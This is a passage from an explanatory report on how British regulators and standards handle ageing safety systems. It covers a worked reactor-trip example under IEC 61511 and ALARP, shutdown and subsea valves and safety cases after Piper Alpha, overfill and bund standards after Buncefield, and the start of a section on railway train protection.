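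Suppose a reactor has had a trip since 1990. Without it, an accident that killed ten workers would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The company's target is 1 in 100,000, so the trip must reduce the risk a hundredfold, which is the top of the SIL 1 range. Crews test the trip once a year and have found it broken four times in the past 20 years. That is 0.2 failures a year, so the trip fails about 1 time in 10 when needed. It therefore reduces the risk only tenfold, to 1 in 10,000 a year. Four failures are too few for a precise estimate, but even a generous estimate is only about a thirtyfold reduction.

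The obvious remedy is a new trip, which would cost £200,000 to install. The owner might instead test the old one ten times a year, because a broken trip would then stay hidden for about a tenth as long:

0.2 × 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, or 1 failure in 100.

This assumes that each test finds every fault and causes none, and that the plant is safe while the trip is out of action. The nine extra tests cost £4,500 a year, at £500 each, if the crew can do them while the reactor runs.

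What the owner must do depends on the rule:

| Rule | If the trip gives a tenfold reduction | If it gives a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption based only on age | Nothing | Nothing |
| ISA 84 clause 1y or IEC 61511 clause 5.2.5.4 | Find the other tenfold reduction, by any suitable method | Keep the trip, and keep collecting evidence that it works |
| ALARP | Close the gap unless the cost is grossly disproportionate, and otherwise do what is reasonably practicable | Consider whether any further measure is reasonably practicable |

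The ISA and IEC clauses do not exempt the trip because of its age, since the owner cannot truthfully determine that it is operating safely. Neither clause makes an exception for cost. The owner can choose between more tests, a new trip and another form of protection, such as a relief valve.

Under ALARP, whether the owner must make an improvement depends partly on its cost. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold reduction would prevent 0.0009 deaths a year, as in the earlier reactor example, so the benefit is again £1,800 a year, or about £54,000 over 40 years discounted at 1.5% a year. The extra tests cost 2.5 times their benefit, so the owner must do them even if gross disproportion begins at a factor of 3. But if every test meant stopping the reactor for a day, the lost profit alone would be £252,000 a year, or 140 times the benefit. The owner would then have to consider the new trip, which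 costs 3.7 times its benefit. If gross disproportion begins at a factor of 10, the owner must fit it. If it begins at a factor of 3, the calculation supports leaving the trip out, although HSE would want more than a calculation to justify a shortfall against good practice, and the owner would still have to look for something cheaper, such as the £30,000 alarm.

The clause can therefore be stricter than ALARP when a trip falls short of its target, because the owner cannot argue that the improvement costs too much. It is more lenient when the trip meets its target, because ALARP might still require the owner to spend up to £2,000 a year to remove the remaining risk, which is valued at £200 a year.

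The clause's weakness is that the company sets the target. If the managers had chosen 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the old trip would have passed. The IEC standards require companies to decide what risk they will tolerate but do not give a figure. A British company that chose a lax target would still have to answer to HSE, because meeting its own target does not show that the risk is ALARP.

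The Association lets an owner wait for a planned outage to correct a shortfall rather than shut down immediately, but the owner must assess the risk in the meantime and take any reasonably practicable interim measures. In this case, the owner could test every three months until the new trip is ready, which would give a fortyfold reduction.

### Whether the clause is a real exemption

According to the consultancy Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), an owner who can make the determination the clause requires does not have to meet the standard's requirements for design and construction. *What Grandfather Clause Never Told Me*, a post on the website of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, argues that the exemption saves little work, because an owner who has checked the original design against today's risk and produced the test and maintenance records has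 already done the most critical parts of ISA 84. Summers went further in 2018 and wrote that "the concept of grandfathering is out of date", because owners must judge old systems by the same performance measures as new ones.

The two sides are mostly describing different parts of the standard. Both accept that the owner has to prove the trip works. The exemption covers how the trip is built, for example whether it has the duplicate sensors or valves that the standard would require in a new one. It can spare an owner an expensive rebuild if the old trip reliably gives a hundredfold reduction in risk, but the owner of the tenfold trip gains almost nothing from it.

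Summers pointed out in 2005 that the exemption clause covers only equipment, so procedures, training, failure records and audits must meet the standard however old the trip is. HSE estimates that about half of IEC 61511 concerns management systems, and it strongly recommends that sites review theirs. Procedures are cheap to change on an old plant, so operators have little basis for using retrofit costs to justify not meeting that half of the standard.

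Summers runs a company that works on these systems, and consultants have an interest in thorough reviews. The 61508 Association, which advises both the owners of old systems and their suppliers, warns that applying all of IEC 61508 to old systems would cost a great deal, reduce risk very little and take scarce experts away from more useful work. That is a good argument for exempting owners from the design rules, but not from the review, which is how an owner would find out that the trip fails 1 time in 10.

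### What ends the exemption

The determination is valid only while the facts it is based on remain true. If the reactor begins to overheat twice as often, the old trip has to provide twice the risk reduction, even though the trip itself has not changed. More frequent faults have the same effect. The Association recommends reviewing each system at least every five years, including checking whether technology or regulators' expectations have changed so much that the system no longer reduces risk to ALARP. Legislation can also set a date by which old equipment must be removed.

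Owners most often lose the exemption by modifying the trip. Under clause 5.2.6.1.9 of the second edition, the owner must analyse the effect of a change before making it, and an assessment must confirm that the modification complies with IEC 61511. Replacing a broken part with an exact duplicate doesn't count as a modification, and neither does fitting an approved substitute that leaves the system unaltered. But replacing old relays with a programmable controller does, even if the owner sees it as an improvement. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' post cites a textbook calculation in which a basic programmable controller made a trip less safe than the simple relays it replaced.

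This rule gives owners a reason to keep old equipment. If installing one new controller makes the whole design standard apply, an owner may prefer to keep repairing relays from 1990 until the spare parts run out. Under ALARP, however, the owner has to consider the better controller even if the old one does not need replacing.

The scope of a modification therefore matters, because owners usually change old systems one piece at a time. The Association expects upgrades to comply fully with the modern standard, but accepts a different approach where new equipment would be incompatible with the existing system. HSE also accepts in its offshore guide that upgrading the whole of an old system may not be reasonably practicable as part of a project on an existing installation. The owner must justify where the new work stops and assess how the new and old parts will work together.

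## North Sea platforms after Piper Alpha

The clause for existing systems in IEC 61511 lets an owner choose the target that an old trip has to meet. After the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, the British government had to decide how much similar freedom to give the operators of more than 200 offshore installations. It set a legal deadline for fitting shutdown valves to pipelines, but let operators decide platform by platform whether to add further valves on the seabed. Each operator also had to satisfy HSE that the crew could shelter from a fire and leave the platform.

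### What failed on Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 the crew of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, restarted a pump without knowing that the previous shift had removed its safety valve. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994) describes what followed. The pump leaked and caused an explosion, and oil from the main pipeline to shore fed the fire. The heat burst a gas riser, the part of a pipeline that climbs from the seabed to the platform. Gas from the line to the neighbouring Tartan platform exploded and made the fire far worse. Smoke entered the accommodation block, where some of the crew had gathered, and nobody organised an evacuation. The disaster killed 167 people. Of the 61 survivors, 28 escaped from the block by climbing down ropes and hoses or jumping into the sea.

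On Piper Alpha, the emergency systems had not kept the gas in the pipelines away from the fire, and the living quarters had not kept out the smoke. Layout contributed heavily to both failures, and it is expensive to change on a finished platform. Onshore, designers can put living quarters far from the gas, but an offshore installation, as Mansfield notes in *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases*, combines a hotel, a heliport, a refinery and a power station in a space often smaller than a football field.

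### Shutdown valves by a fixed date

The energy secretary made the *Offshore Installations (Emergency Pipe-line Valve) Regulations 1989* within a year of the disaster, while the public inquiry was still sitting. Every riser carrying a flammable or toxic substance, apart from the narrowest pipes, had to have a valve that could block the flow. The valve had to close automatically if it lost its control signal or if the platform's emergency shutdown system operated, and a person beside it also had to be able to close it. New pipelines had to comply from construction. Existing ones had about 18 months, until 31 December 1990, after which they could not be used unless they complied.

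The phrase "reasonably practicable" appears in only two of the requirements, on shielding the valve from damage and on how far down the riser to put it. An operator could therefore argue about the valve's exact position but not about whether to have one. Old platforms and fields close to the end of their lives got no exemption.

Operators had to fit or move a valve on 192 risers. They had finished 164 by the end of March 1991, three months after the deadline, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament. Twenty-five of the other 28 were in the Brent field, where the pipelines stayed shut until the valves were in place. Ministers reported in December 1991 that the work was complete.

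HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the cost of these valves at around £800 million, or a little over £4 million for each riser. Nobody had to show that a particular valve was worth that much. Checking and moving valves was cheaper and may have been among the most useful work, because Piper Alpha had shown that a valve in the wrong place can be useless. The operators' trade association, UKOOA (later Oil & Gas UK), reported that companies checked the position of 400 valves and moved 150.

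The deadline got the valves installed but did not ensure that operators maintained them. The duty is now in the Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996, which require the valves to be in efficient working order. HSE inspected the valves in 2006 and 2007 and found that operators typically managed testing and records "relatively poorly", according to its *Pipeline Riser emergency shut down valves*.

### Subsea valves, platform by platform

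A valve above the sea surface cannot stop a leak from the riser below it, so if the riser breaks near the surface, all the gas in the pipeline can escape beside the platform. A second valve on the seabed traps most of that gas. With a 20-kilometre pipeline and a subsea valve 200 metres from the platform, only about 1% of the gas is between that valve and the platform.

Ministers at first meant to require these valves as well. In February 1990 the energy minister told the Commons that he hoped to make regulations early in 1991, and that operators had already chosen at least 25 more pipelines for subsea isolation. Hansard (1990) lists the pipelines that had it by then. But in November 1990 Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended against an immediate requirement. Hansard records that he wanted operators to demonstrate, for each installation, that they had made adequate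 provision against the hazards from risers and pipelines.

Many operators fitted the valves anyway. UKOOA counted 10 subsea isolation systems in the North Sea before Piper Alpha and another 57 after it, at a cost of more than £250 million, or about £4.4 million each. (In December 1991 a minister gave a figure of 40 pipelines, according to Hansard, so the two counts probably use different definitions.)

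The best-known figure against the valves comes from BP. *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis* (Rushton, 2006), a set of slides by an HSE inspector, gives the cost per life saved as £80 million. Rushton took the figure from a 1994 conference paper on BP's method, which the company had since revised. BP divided the yearly cost of a measure, less the losses it would save the company, by the number of deaths it would prevent each year. It considered anything above $10 million per life not worthwhile except in extraordinary circumstances. The slide does not name the platforms or give the assumptions behind the £80 million, so the figure is best read as one company's second-hand estimate.

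Taken at face value, it would excuse almost any operator. In the same slides, Rushton valued a life at £1.3 million and thought disproportion factors above about 30 were rare. The BP figure implies a factor of about 60.

Operators spent £250 million on the 57 valve systems. At £80 million per life, that would save about three people. If the systems prevented one accident as bad as Piper Alpha, the cost would be £1.5 million per life. The case for them therefore depends mostly on the chance of a burst riser, which is very hard to estimate because bursts are so rare.

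Whether an operator must fit a valve also depends on how many people are nearby. Suppose a valve costs £4.4 million and lasts 20 years, preventing a death is valued at £1 million (closer to the prices of the time), and a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at 10 times the benefit. Ignoring discounting, the operator must fit the valve if it would prevent at least 0.44 deaths over the 20 years. If a riser fire would kill 100 people, the valve need only cut the annual chance of a fire by about 1 in 4,500. If it would kill 10, the cut must be ten times as large, about 1 in 450. The operator of a crowded platform might therefore have to fit a valve that the operator of a small one would not, even if their pipelines were identical.

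### Refuges, escape routes and the safety case

The government accepted all 106 recommendations in Cullen's report. The main one was that the operator of every installation, old or new, should submit a safety case to the regulator for acceptance. Cullen also wanted some studies done "forthwith", without waiting for new legislation. According to Mansfield, these studies covered how smoke and gas could reach the accommodation, whether the emergency systems would survive an accident, and how the crew would get off.

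The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 came into force on 31 May 1993. Operators of existing installations had to submit their safety cases by 30 November 1993 and could keep operating while HSE assessed the cases. From 30 November 1995 it was illegal to operate without an accepted case.

The regulations required every safety case, including those for old platforms, to show that the operator had taken, or would take, measures to reduce the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. The main allowance for existing installations was that their operators could describe remedial work they had not yet done, and HSE could accept the case on that basis.

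A platform also needed a temporary refuge where the crew could decide what to do. Mansfield explains that it should have a means of communicating with the outside and instruments to show how the fire is spreading and whether the water deluge and shutdown systems are working. The crew also needed protected routes from the refuge to the lifeboats, because a refuge that keeps out smoke is of little use if fire blocks the routes before the crew can leave.

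Barrell, the head of HSE's offshore division, explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that the right refuge would depend on each installation and its hazards. Operators had complained that the proposals suited only large production platforms. HSE accepted that small installations, mobile ones and those with no permanent crew might need something different. But Barrell rejected making everything negotiable and said there would still be minimum standards.

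Baily (1996), an HSE official, reports in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that HSE accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by the deadline and refused none. Baily explains that operators had too little time to finish every improvement, so HSE accepted many cases based on a continuing programme of work. By August 1996, companies were reconsidering some of the measures they had promised, and HSE inspectors were assessing their arguments for alternatives.

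Some of those alternatives may well have been better. Still, HSE had the most power over an operator before accepting its safety case, when a refusal would have shut the platform. Afterwards HSE had to rely on inspection and on the operator's legal duty to comply with the accepted case.

### What operators fitted, and what they could not

Researchers at Aberdeen University collected costs from 16 oil companies and three drilling companies for HSE's evaluation. Between 1992 and 1995 these companies reported the following spending on remedial work:

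| Work | Cost (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Temporary refuges | 202 |
| Moving or separating accommodation | 121 |
| Shutdown valves and subsea valves | 78 |
| Gas detection | 70 |
| Fire protection | 42 |
| Evacuation, escape and rescue | 28 |
| Moving risers | 0 |
| Other | 240 |
| Total | 780 |

Moving a gas riser away from the living quarters would deal with the hazard at its source, but it would mean rebuilding much of the platform. Operators instead spent the most on protecting people from fire.

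The researchers estimated that from 1988 to 1995 the whole industry spent between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion, at 1995 prices, in response to the disaster. Of this, £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion was due to the Safety Case Regulations. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Complete Safety Improvements* (1995) reported that UKOOA claimed a total of £5 billion, about twice as much. Companies found it hard to separate safety spending from ordinary work on their platforms, which may explain part of the difference.

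Shell, which had 29 safety cases to prepare, spent an average of about £20 million per installation on remedial work. BP expected to spend £50 million on post-Piper measures for its Miller platform, which began production in 1992. The figures are not directly comparable, because Miller was large and Shell's average includes smaller installations. BP's money paid for blast protection and more separation between modules. These were the main reasons the platform's upper structure became 2,000 tonnes heavier, and an old platform might not bear that extra load.

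By March 1995 HSE had recorded one clear case of an installation that left rather than meet the standard. The owner of a semi-submersible drilling rig had not shown that the risks were tolerable or committed to upgrading the rig, and it withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. A rig can drill elsewhere with the same risks, whereas the operator of a fixed platform has to improve it or close it. HSE's examples of major changes include no fixed platform that closed because it could not be improved. For one fixed platform, HSE questioned whether the risk was low enough for the operator to rely on ALARP at all, and the operator brought its safety upgrades forward by up to a year.

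### Risk before and after

HSE compared the calculated risks on 13 installations before and after the improvements their operators had planned. The expected number of deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three large platforms from the 1970s accounted for 82% of the reduction. The table compares those three with two others.

| Installation | Production began | People on board | Yearly risk of death before | Yearly risk of death after |
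|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete platform | 1970 | 183 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Steel platform | 1978 | 155 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Steel platform | 1978 | 214 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Steel platform | 1993 | 146 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Complex of several structures | 1968 | 43 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 4,000 |

The original risk on all three large old platforms was above HSE's limit for workers of 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE's figures are for somebody who is always on board. Crews spend about half the year ashore, but even half the original risk would exceed the limit.

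Before the work, the three platforms had five to nine times the risk that the 1993 platform would have after its own improvements. Afterwards they had 1.2 to 1.9 times that risk, so retrofitting had closed most of the gap between old and new. Age did not fully explain the differences in risk, since the 1968 complex was safer than the 1993 platform both before and after the work.

Operators and their contractors calculated these predictions before much of the work was finished. HSE thought before-and-after comparisons more reliable than the individual figures, because many of the errors cancel out. It also accepted that some of the reduction came from changes operators were making for commercial reasons.

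The absolute figures look high. Even after the improvements, the calculation implies one death a year for every 1,900 workers on the 13 installations, nearly eight times the actual 1999/00 rate in mining and quarrying, which includes offshore oil and gas. Some gap is expected, because the calculation allows for disasters and an ordinary year has none. Cautious assumptions may account for the rest.

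UKOOA said that the frequency of injuries fell by 44% between 1988-89 and 1993-94, and that the risk of a major disaster had fallen by an estimated 90%. HSE had also predicted a 90% reduction in risk, but the reduction at its 13 installations was smaller. The injury rate was measured rather than estimated, but it mostly counts accidents such as falls and crushed fingers, so it is weak evidence about explosions. A UKOOA director had called it "a simplistic measure".

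### Whether similar platforms got similar protection

Some differences in protection between platforms were justified. A refuge for 200 people beside a gas compressor needs more protection than one for ten people on a small gas platform, and the ALARP test is supposed to produce that result. But two nearly identical platforms could also end up with different protection because their operators hired different analysts.

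In *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases*, HSE assessors Brighton, Feamley and Brearley (1995) reviewed the methods in about 250 safety cases. On older installations, the choice of upgrades often depended on cost-benefit analysis. But the assessors found that differences in calculated risk between platforms might reflect differences in methods, data and assumptions rather than actual safety.

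Predictions of explosion damage were "disturbingly divergent". In some safety cases, predicted damage to a module began at a pressure of 0.3 bar and was almost total at 0.6 bar, while in others it was insignificant below 1 bar. Suppose two identical platforms could each suffer a 0.6 bar explosion, and their operators are considering a £3 million blast wall. The wall could be worth a great deal to an operator whose analysis shows the explosion destroying the module, but nothing to one whose analysis shows no significant damage. Both operators could apply the gross disproportion test correctly and reach opposite answers about whether to build the wall.

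Some analysts also left out small leaks without showing that they were harmless, although small leaks are by far the most common. HSE's questions led some operators to redo their calculations, which changed the predicted risk significantly. That helped, but HSE had only two years to assess all the existing installations and did not impose a common method.

Subsea valves were also unevenly spread. About four-fifths of the pipelines on the minister's list in February 1990 ran to the Claymore or Tartan platforms, which both had pipeline links to Piper Alpha. The list shows only an early stage, because operators added many more systems over the next two years. By contrast, operators fitted above-water shutdown valves to every riser that the 1989 regulations covered.

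That consistency probably meant spending some of the £800 million on valves that a careful cost-benefit analysis would have rejected. The extra spending was probably justified because the valves were simple and did the same job on every platform. A national design for refuges would have been much harder to justify, because platforms differ in size, layout and crew. HSE could still have required all operators to use the same assumptions about leaks and explosions while leaving them free to choose their own solutions.

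Safety cases are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare two similar platforms to see whether their protection differs and why.

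## Fuel depots after Buncefield

HSE let each North Sea operator make its own assumptions about leaks and explosions, and operators of similar platforms reached very different answers. After the Buncefield explosion in December 2005, HSE and the environmental regulators instead negotiated common standards with the companies that run Britain's fuel depots. They demanded nearly as much of old depots as of new ones to stop petrol tanks overflowing. They expected less of old depots when it came to containing fuel that had already escaped, and gave some of them up to 20 years to make improvements.

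### How the tank overflowed

Buncefield, in Hertfordshire, was the fifth largest fuel distribution site in the UK. HSE and the Environment Agency jointly regulate such sites as the Competent Authority under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations. They published their account of the accident, *Buncefield*, after the criminal trials had ended.

Petrol began flowing by pipeline into Tank 912, which held 6 million litres, on the evening of Saturday 10 December.

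1. At 03:05 on Sunday the tank's gauge stuck. The level on the control room screen stopped rising while the tank went on filling. All three of the gauge's alarms relied on the same reading, so none of them sounded.
2. A separate high-level switch should have sounded another alarm and closed the pipeline valves automatically. It did neither.
3. At 05:37 petrol started to spill from vents in the roof. Shortly before the explosion the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told the supervisors.
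4. There was no wind, and a cloud of vapour spread until it was about 360 metres across and covered part of an industrial estate.
5. At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped.

The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the industrial estate was quiet so early on a Sunday. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers called the accident Britain's most costly industrial disaster in *Management flaws lay behind Buncefield disaster*.

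Old equipment was not the main problem at Buncefield. The depot already had an automatic shutdown separate from the gauge, which regulators later demanded of every similar depot, and its switch was only 17 months old. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The manufacturer had not made this clear, and the installers, who seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, left it off. The lever could then drop and disable the switch. The gauge had stuck 14 times between the end of August and the explosion, and nobody had found out why. A padlock and a proper fault log would have cost almost nothing on a plant of any age.

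The next line of defence was the bund, the wall and floor meant to hold whatever escapes from a tank. Engineers call the tank and its pipes primary containment, the bund secondary containment, and anything further out, such as kerbs and lagoons, tertiary containment. Several bunds at Buncefield leaked where pipes passed through the walls and where fire destroyed the sealant between concrete slabs. The worst had no waterstops, the strips that builders embed across a joint to keep it watertight. Fuel, water and foam ran off the site, and pollutants reached the chalk aquifer below but did not affect drinking water supplies.

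One of the leaking bunds was built as recently as 2002. Its operator had specified a structure that would hold liquid, but failed to check later changes to the project, and the builders fitted no waterstops. Another bund, which had metal waterstops, leaked very little even though fuel burned inside it.

### What regulators asked of new and existing depots

Inspectors checked more than 100 depots in 2006, and the regulators identified 50 that posed the same potential risk as Buncefield. They then worked with trade associations and unions on standards for these sites, first in a task group and later in the Process Safety Leadership Group. The group's final report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (HSE, 2009), covers petrol tanks that have walls more than 5 metres high and fill at more than 100 cubic metres an hour.

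Owners of existing petrol tanks had six months to compare them with the standards and nine months to agree an improvement plan with the regulators. Every tank needed overfill protection rated at least SIL 1, meaning that it fails no more than 1 time in 10 when needed.

The regulators had already set out a wider policy on spills in the COMAH Competent Authority's *Containment of Bulk Hazardous Liquids at COMAH Establishments* (2008). It applied to new sites immediately, and to existing sites as far as was reasonably practicable. Together, the two documents and the timetable that the regulators agreed for automatic shutdown come to this:

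| Item | New depot | Existing depot |
|---|---|---|
| Overfill protection | Automatic shutdown, separate from the gauge, to at least SIL 1 | The same, within two to five years where the depot lacked it, unless it would create a more serious risk elsewhere |
| Emergency valve on the outlet pipe | Remotely operated, fire-safe, and closes by itself if it loses power | The same if a site assessment finds it reasonably practicable |
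| Tank design | Current design standard | A recognised standard from when the tank was made, or a comparison with today's if it never met one |
| Joints in bund walls | Metal waterstops and fire-resistant sealant | At least steel plates and fire-resistant sealant, with regular inspection |
| Pipes through bund walls | None if reasonably practicable, otherwise a fire-resistant seal built into the wall | Steel plates and fire-resistant sealant where the existing seal is inadequate |
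| Bund floor | Impermeable | Impermeable as far as reasonably practicable |
| Timing of containment work | Immediate | In stages, over 10 to 20 years in some cases |

The row on tank design is close to a grandfather clause, because a tank built properly to the code of its day can stay. The row on overfill protection is much stricter. HSE accepted that full compliance might not be reasonably practicable on an existing site, but the exception it spelled out depends on safety, not cost. For example, an owner might show that suddenly closing a valve would endanger the refinery that feeds the tank. Even then, the owner must provide SIL 1 protection and show that the alternative reduces the risk as effectively.

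### Why bund floors take longer than instruments

Crews can add automatic shutdown to one tank at a time, doing much of the work outside the tank. Most depots supplied by cross-country pipelines already had automatic shutdown by 2008, according to the UK Government's *The Buncefield Investigation* (2008).

Stopping the flow safely was harder at depots supplied by ships and refineries, because closing a valve too quickly can cause problems upstream. While the regulators and industry researched a safe method, operators had to leave enough empty space at the top of each tank to stop the flow before it overflowed. Operators can do this with any tank, but it reduces how much they can store.

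An impermeable floor is difficult to add beneath an existing tank. The owner can line the ground around the tank, but petrol leaking through its base would still go straight into the soil. Putting a liner underneath would mean emptying and cleaning the tank, then lifting it or cutting out its floor. HSE reported several significant leaks from tank bases, but in 2009 it knew of no consolidated guidance on lining the ground beneath existing tanks.

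Lining the rest of the bund has problems too. Clay resists fire well, but spreading and compacting it by machine may be unsafe beside tanks in service. Plastic liners burn readily unless they are covered, and faults can go unnoticed where the liners meet pipes. Concrete lasts, but its joints need constant maintenance.

The regulators accepted partial measures for many of these gaps:

- **Bund joints.** Inserting a waterstop into a finished wall can weaken the joint. Owners could instead bolt stainless steel plates, at least 20 centimetres wide and 6 millimetres thick, over fire-resistant sealant. They then have to inspect the sealant frequently and replace it as it ages.
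- **Outlet valves.** Some tanks had powered valves that would not close by themselves if the power failed. Replacing them was often not reasonably practicable, so owners could protect the cables from fire and test the valves more often.
- **Spills beyond the bund.** Owners could use kerbs, ramps and drain seals to keep liquid on the site.

Buncefield provides some evidence for the steel plates, because joints with plates over plastic waterstops survived the fire. A bund with plates but no waterstops leaked slightly when firefighters stored liquid in it, although it had not been through the fire. Many older bunds now rely on plates without waterstops, and the group recommended further fire tests.

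Better instruments can also reduce the bund capacity an owner needs. A bund should normally hold 110% of the capacity of its largest tank or 25% of the total capacity of the tanks inside it, whichever is greater. If the overfill protection is good enough, HSE lets owners base the 110% on a tank's highest safe filling level instead of its overflow level. An old bund that is slightly too small might therefore pass once its tanks have reliable shutdown systems.

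The COMAH Competent Authority spread the containment work over many years partly to avoid disrupting fuel supplies. Disruption to customers does not count in the ALARP test, but the regulators let it affect when an owner did the work. This seems sensible, since closing tanks at 50 depots at once could have caused shortages.

The delay makes it easier to avoid the work altogether, because an owner can later argue that the depot's remaining life is too short to justify it. The policy partly guards against this, because each improvement plan must give completion dates that the regulators accept, and the highest-risk sites must be improved first.

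### Compliance and later guidance

The first demands were the easiest to meet. About 90% of operators had made eight priority improvements by the deadline in early 2007, and the regulators took enforcement action where progress was unsatisfactory. Compliance with the next 16 recommendations reached 75% by mid-2008. By November 2008 just over 80% of sites had overfill protection to at least SIL 1 or a plan to install it. The Environment Agency had received 70% of the containment plans due from the highest-risk sites.

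The last two figures count plans as well as finished work, so they give little indication of how many bunds had improved. HSE's inspectors still have one guide for following up Buncefield and another for secondary and tertiary containment, both listed in HSE's *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides*. A 20-year programme that began in 2008 would run until 2028.

Five companies were convicted over the accident and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. Total, which ran the depot, was fined £2.6 million, and the company that maintained the gauge was fined £1,000. The judge remarked that the prosecution had not made cost cutting a major part of its case, and that the failings had more to do with slackness, inefficiency and complacency. A better cost-benefit analysis would not have corrected these failings.

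Later guidance has added detail without removing the distinction between old and new:

- The Energy Institute's *Guidance on risk assessment and conceptual design of tertiary containment systems* (2013) deals with stores of petroleum and other fuels.
- Walton (2014), in *Containment systems for the prevention of pollution*, covers both the design of new bunds and the repair and upgrading of existing ones.
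- The COMAH Competent Authority's *All Measures Necessary* (2016) tells environmental inspectors how to judge whether a site has done enough, and includes a template for showing that a risk is ALARP.

The COMAH Regulations 2015 replaced the 1999 version and kept the duty to take all measures necessary, which HSE treats as the same test as ALARP.

### Whether an agreed standard worked better than separate calculations

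Suppose each depot had used its own cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to install overfill protection. One depot has 20 years left, and an automatic shutdown there would cost £200,000. Without it, the chance of an overfill catching fire is 1 in 10,000 each year. The shutdown would remove 90% of that risk.

Before 2005, an analyst might have expected a fire inside the bund that killed one person. The shutdown would then be worth £180 a year, or about £3,100 over 20 years at the 1.5% discount rate, and would cost 65 times that. After Buncefield, the analyst might expect an explosion that killed 20 people, which raises the benefit to about £62,000 and lowers the ratio of cost to benefit to 3.2. If the explosion would also destroy a £100 million depot, the owner's expected saving is about £128,000. Deducting this from the cost lowers the ratio to 1.2.

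An honest analyst would have rejected the shutdown before the accident and accepted it afterwards. A standard agreed in 2004 might also have wrongly left it out, since the COMAH Competent Authority concluded that nobody could reasonably have anticipated so severe an explosion. Once people knew such an explosion was possible, however, the agreed standard applied the lesson to every depot at once. Fifty analysts working separately might have taken years to revise their figures, and some would have justified leaving them unchanged.

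The record on outlet valves suggests that this worry is realistic. HSE already had a method for deciding, site by site, whether a tank needed a remotely operated valve, but reviewers found that some owners had simply asserted that the valves were not reasonably practicable. Where owners followed the method properly and found that a tank with only manual valves needed a remote one, fitting it was worthwhile. Many assessments of tertiary containment had a similar fault. They were based on how long firefighters could spray water before the site's existing capacity overflowed, instead of on how much water a fire would need.

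Careful site-by-site analysis can identify good measures that a national standard might not include. *ALARPing risk reduction measures* (Davy, Turner and Craig, 2019) describes how EDF Energy assessed spills of fuel oil and water-treatment chemicals at its nuclear power stations. At the first station, the team considered 46 possible improvements and studied 12 in detail. The best one for fuel oil was an alarm that detects oil on water where the drains discharge. It cost £50,000 and was worth £124,000.

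The same study also reveals how fragile the calculations are. The most that the team could justify spending on a measure was

value of preventing the pollution × disproportion factor × yearly reduction in its chance × remaining life.

Regulators have not endorsed a money value for environmental harm, so the team had to choose one. The station's remaining life was also uncertain, because EDF has often moved its stations' closing dates. Installing the oil alarm reduced the station's total risk enough to lower the disproportion factor. With the lower factor, the cost of one of the eight options for a different chemical became grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

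*Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* (Rushton and Finch, 2018) describes a further difficulty for owners of old plant. The original designers often left no record of why they thought their precautions sufficient. The present owner has to show that the designers were right at the time, and that later changes in the plant, technology and prices do not justify more precautions. An agreed standard spares the owner most of that work.

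Because the standard is uniform, a depot with only two people nearby would have to fit the same shutdown, at a cost of about 12 times its benefit even after deducting the owner's savings. Companies helped to write the standard, and SIL 1 is the lowest grade in the scale, but the UK Government considered SIL 1 significantly more reliable than the systems common in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States before Buncefield. The owner must also carry out a risk assessment, which can raise the required grade above SIL 1 but cannot lower it.

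I think that combination settled the question of overfill protection better than separate calculations would have.

 

The agreement did much less for bunds. Sites differ too much in layout, soil and drainage for one design to suit them all, so the regulators agreed a goal and a planning process and left each owner to argue about what was reasonably practicable. The agreement was also limited in the liquids it covered. In 2009 the regulators and industry had not yet decided how far the standards should apply to other liquids that can form a large vapour cloud, and owners of tanks holding those liquids only had to take the guidance into account.

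## Train protection on Britain's railways

Regulators set a minimum for overfill protection at fuel depots and let owners argue about most other measures. The law on train protection is similar. Since 2004, main-line operators have had to use a basic system that automatically brakes trains at the most dangerous red signals, whatever it costs. They must use a better system wherever that is reasonably practicable. The basic system was meant to be a stopgap for about ten years, but most of the network still relies on it.

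### Three ways to stop a train

Drivers on British railways passed red signals 596 times in 1999/2000. Few of these mistakes hurt anyone, and they caused fatal accidents less than once every two years, according to Dyer in *The future for UK train protection systems*. But a fatal accident could kill dozens of people. Engineers have developed three kinds of protection.

The oldest system is the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which British Rail, the former state railway, installed between the 1950s and the 1980s. It sounds a warning in the cab as the train approaches a red signal and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. But if the driver cancels the warning and carries on, AWS does nothing more.

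The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) adds two pairs of radio loops to the track. The first pair is a speed trap some way before the signal. One loop starts a timer on the train. If the signal is red and the train reaches the other loop before the time is up, the brakes come on. The second pair is at the signal itself and stops any train that passes it at red, whatever its speed.

Beyond each signal is a safety margin, called the overlap, before the point where a train could hit something. Dyer gives 74 mph as the highest speed from which basic TPWS can stop a train within the standard overlap of 200 yards (183 metres), assuming the brakes slow it at 12% of the acceleration of gravity. A train braking at that rate from 74 mph needs about 465 metres to stop, so the speed trap has to be nearly 300 metres before the signal. The loops at the signal could stop a train within the overlap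 only from speeds up to about 46 mph.

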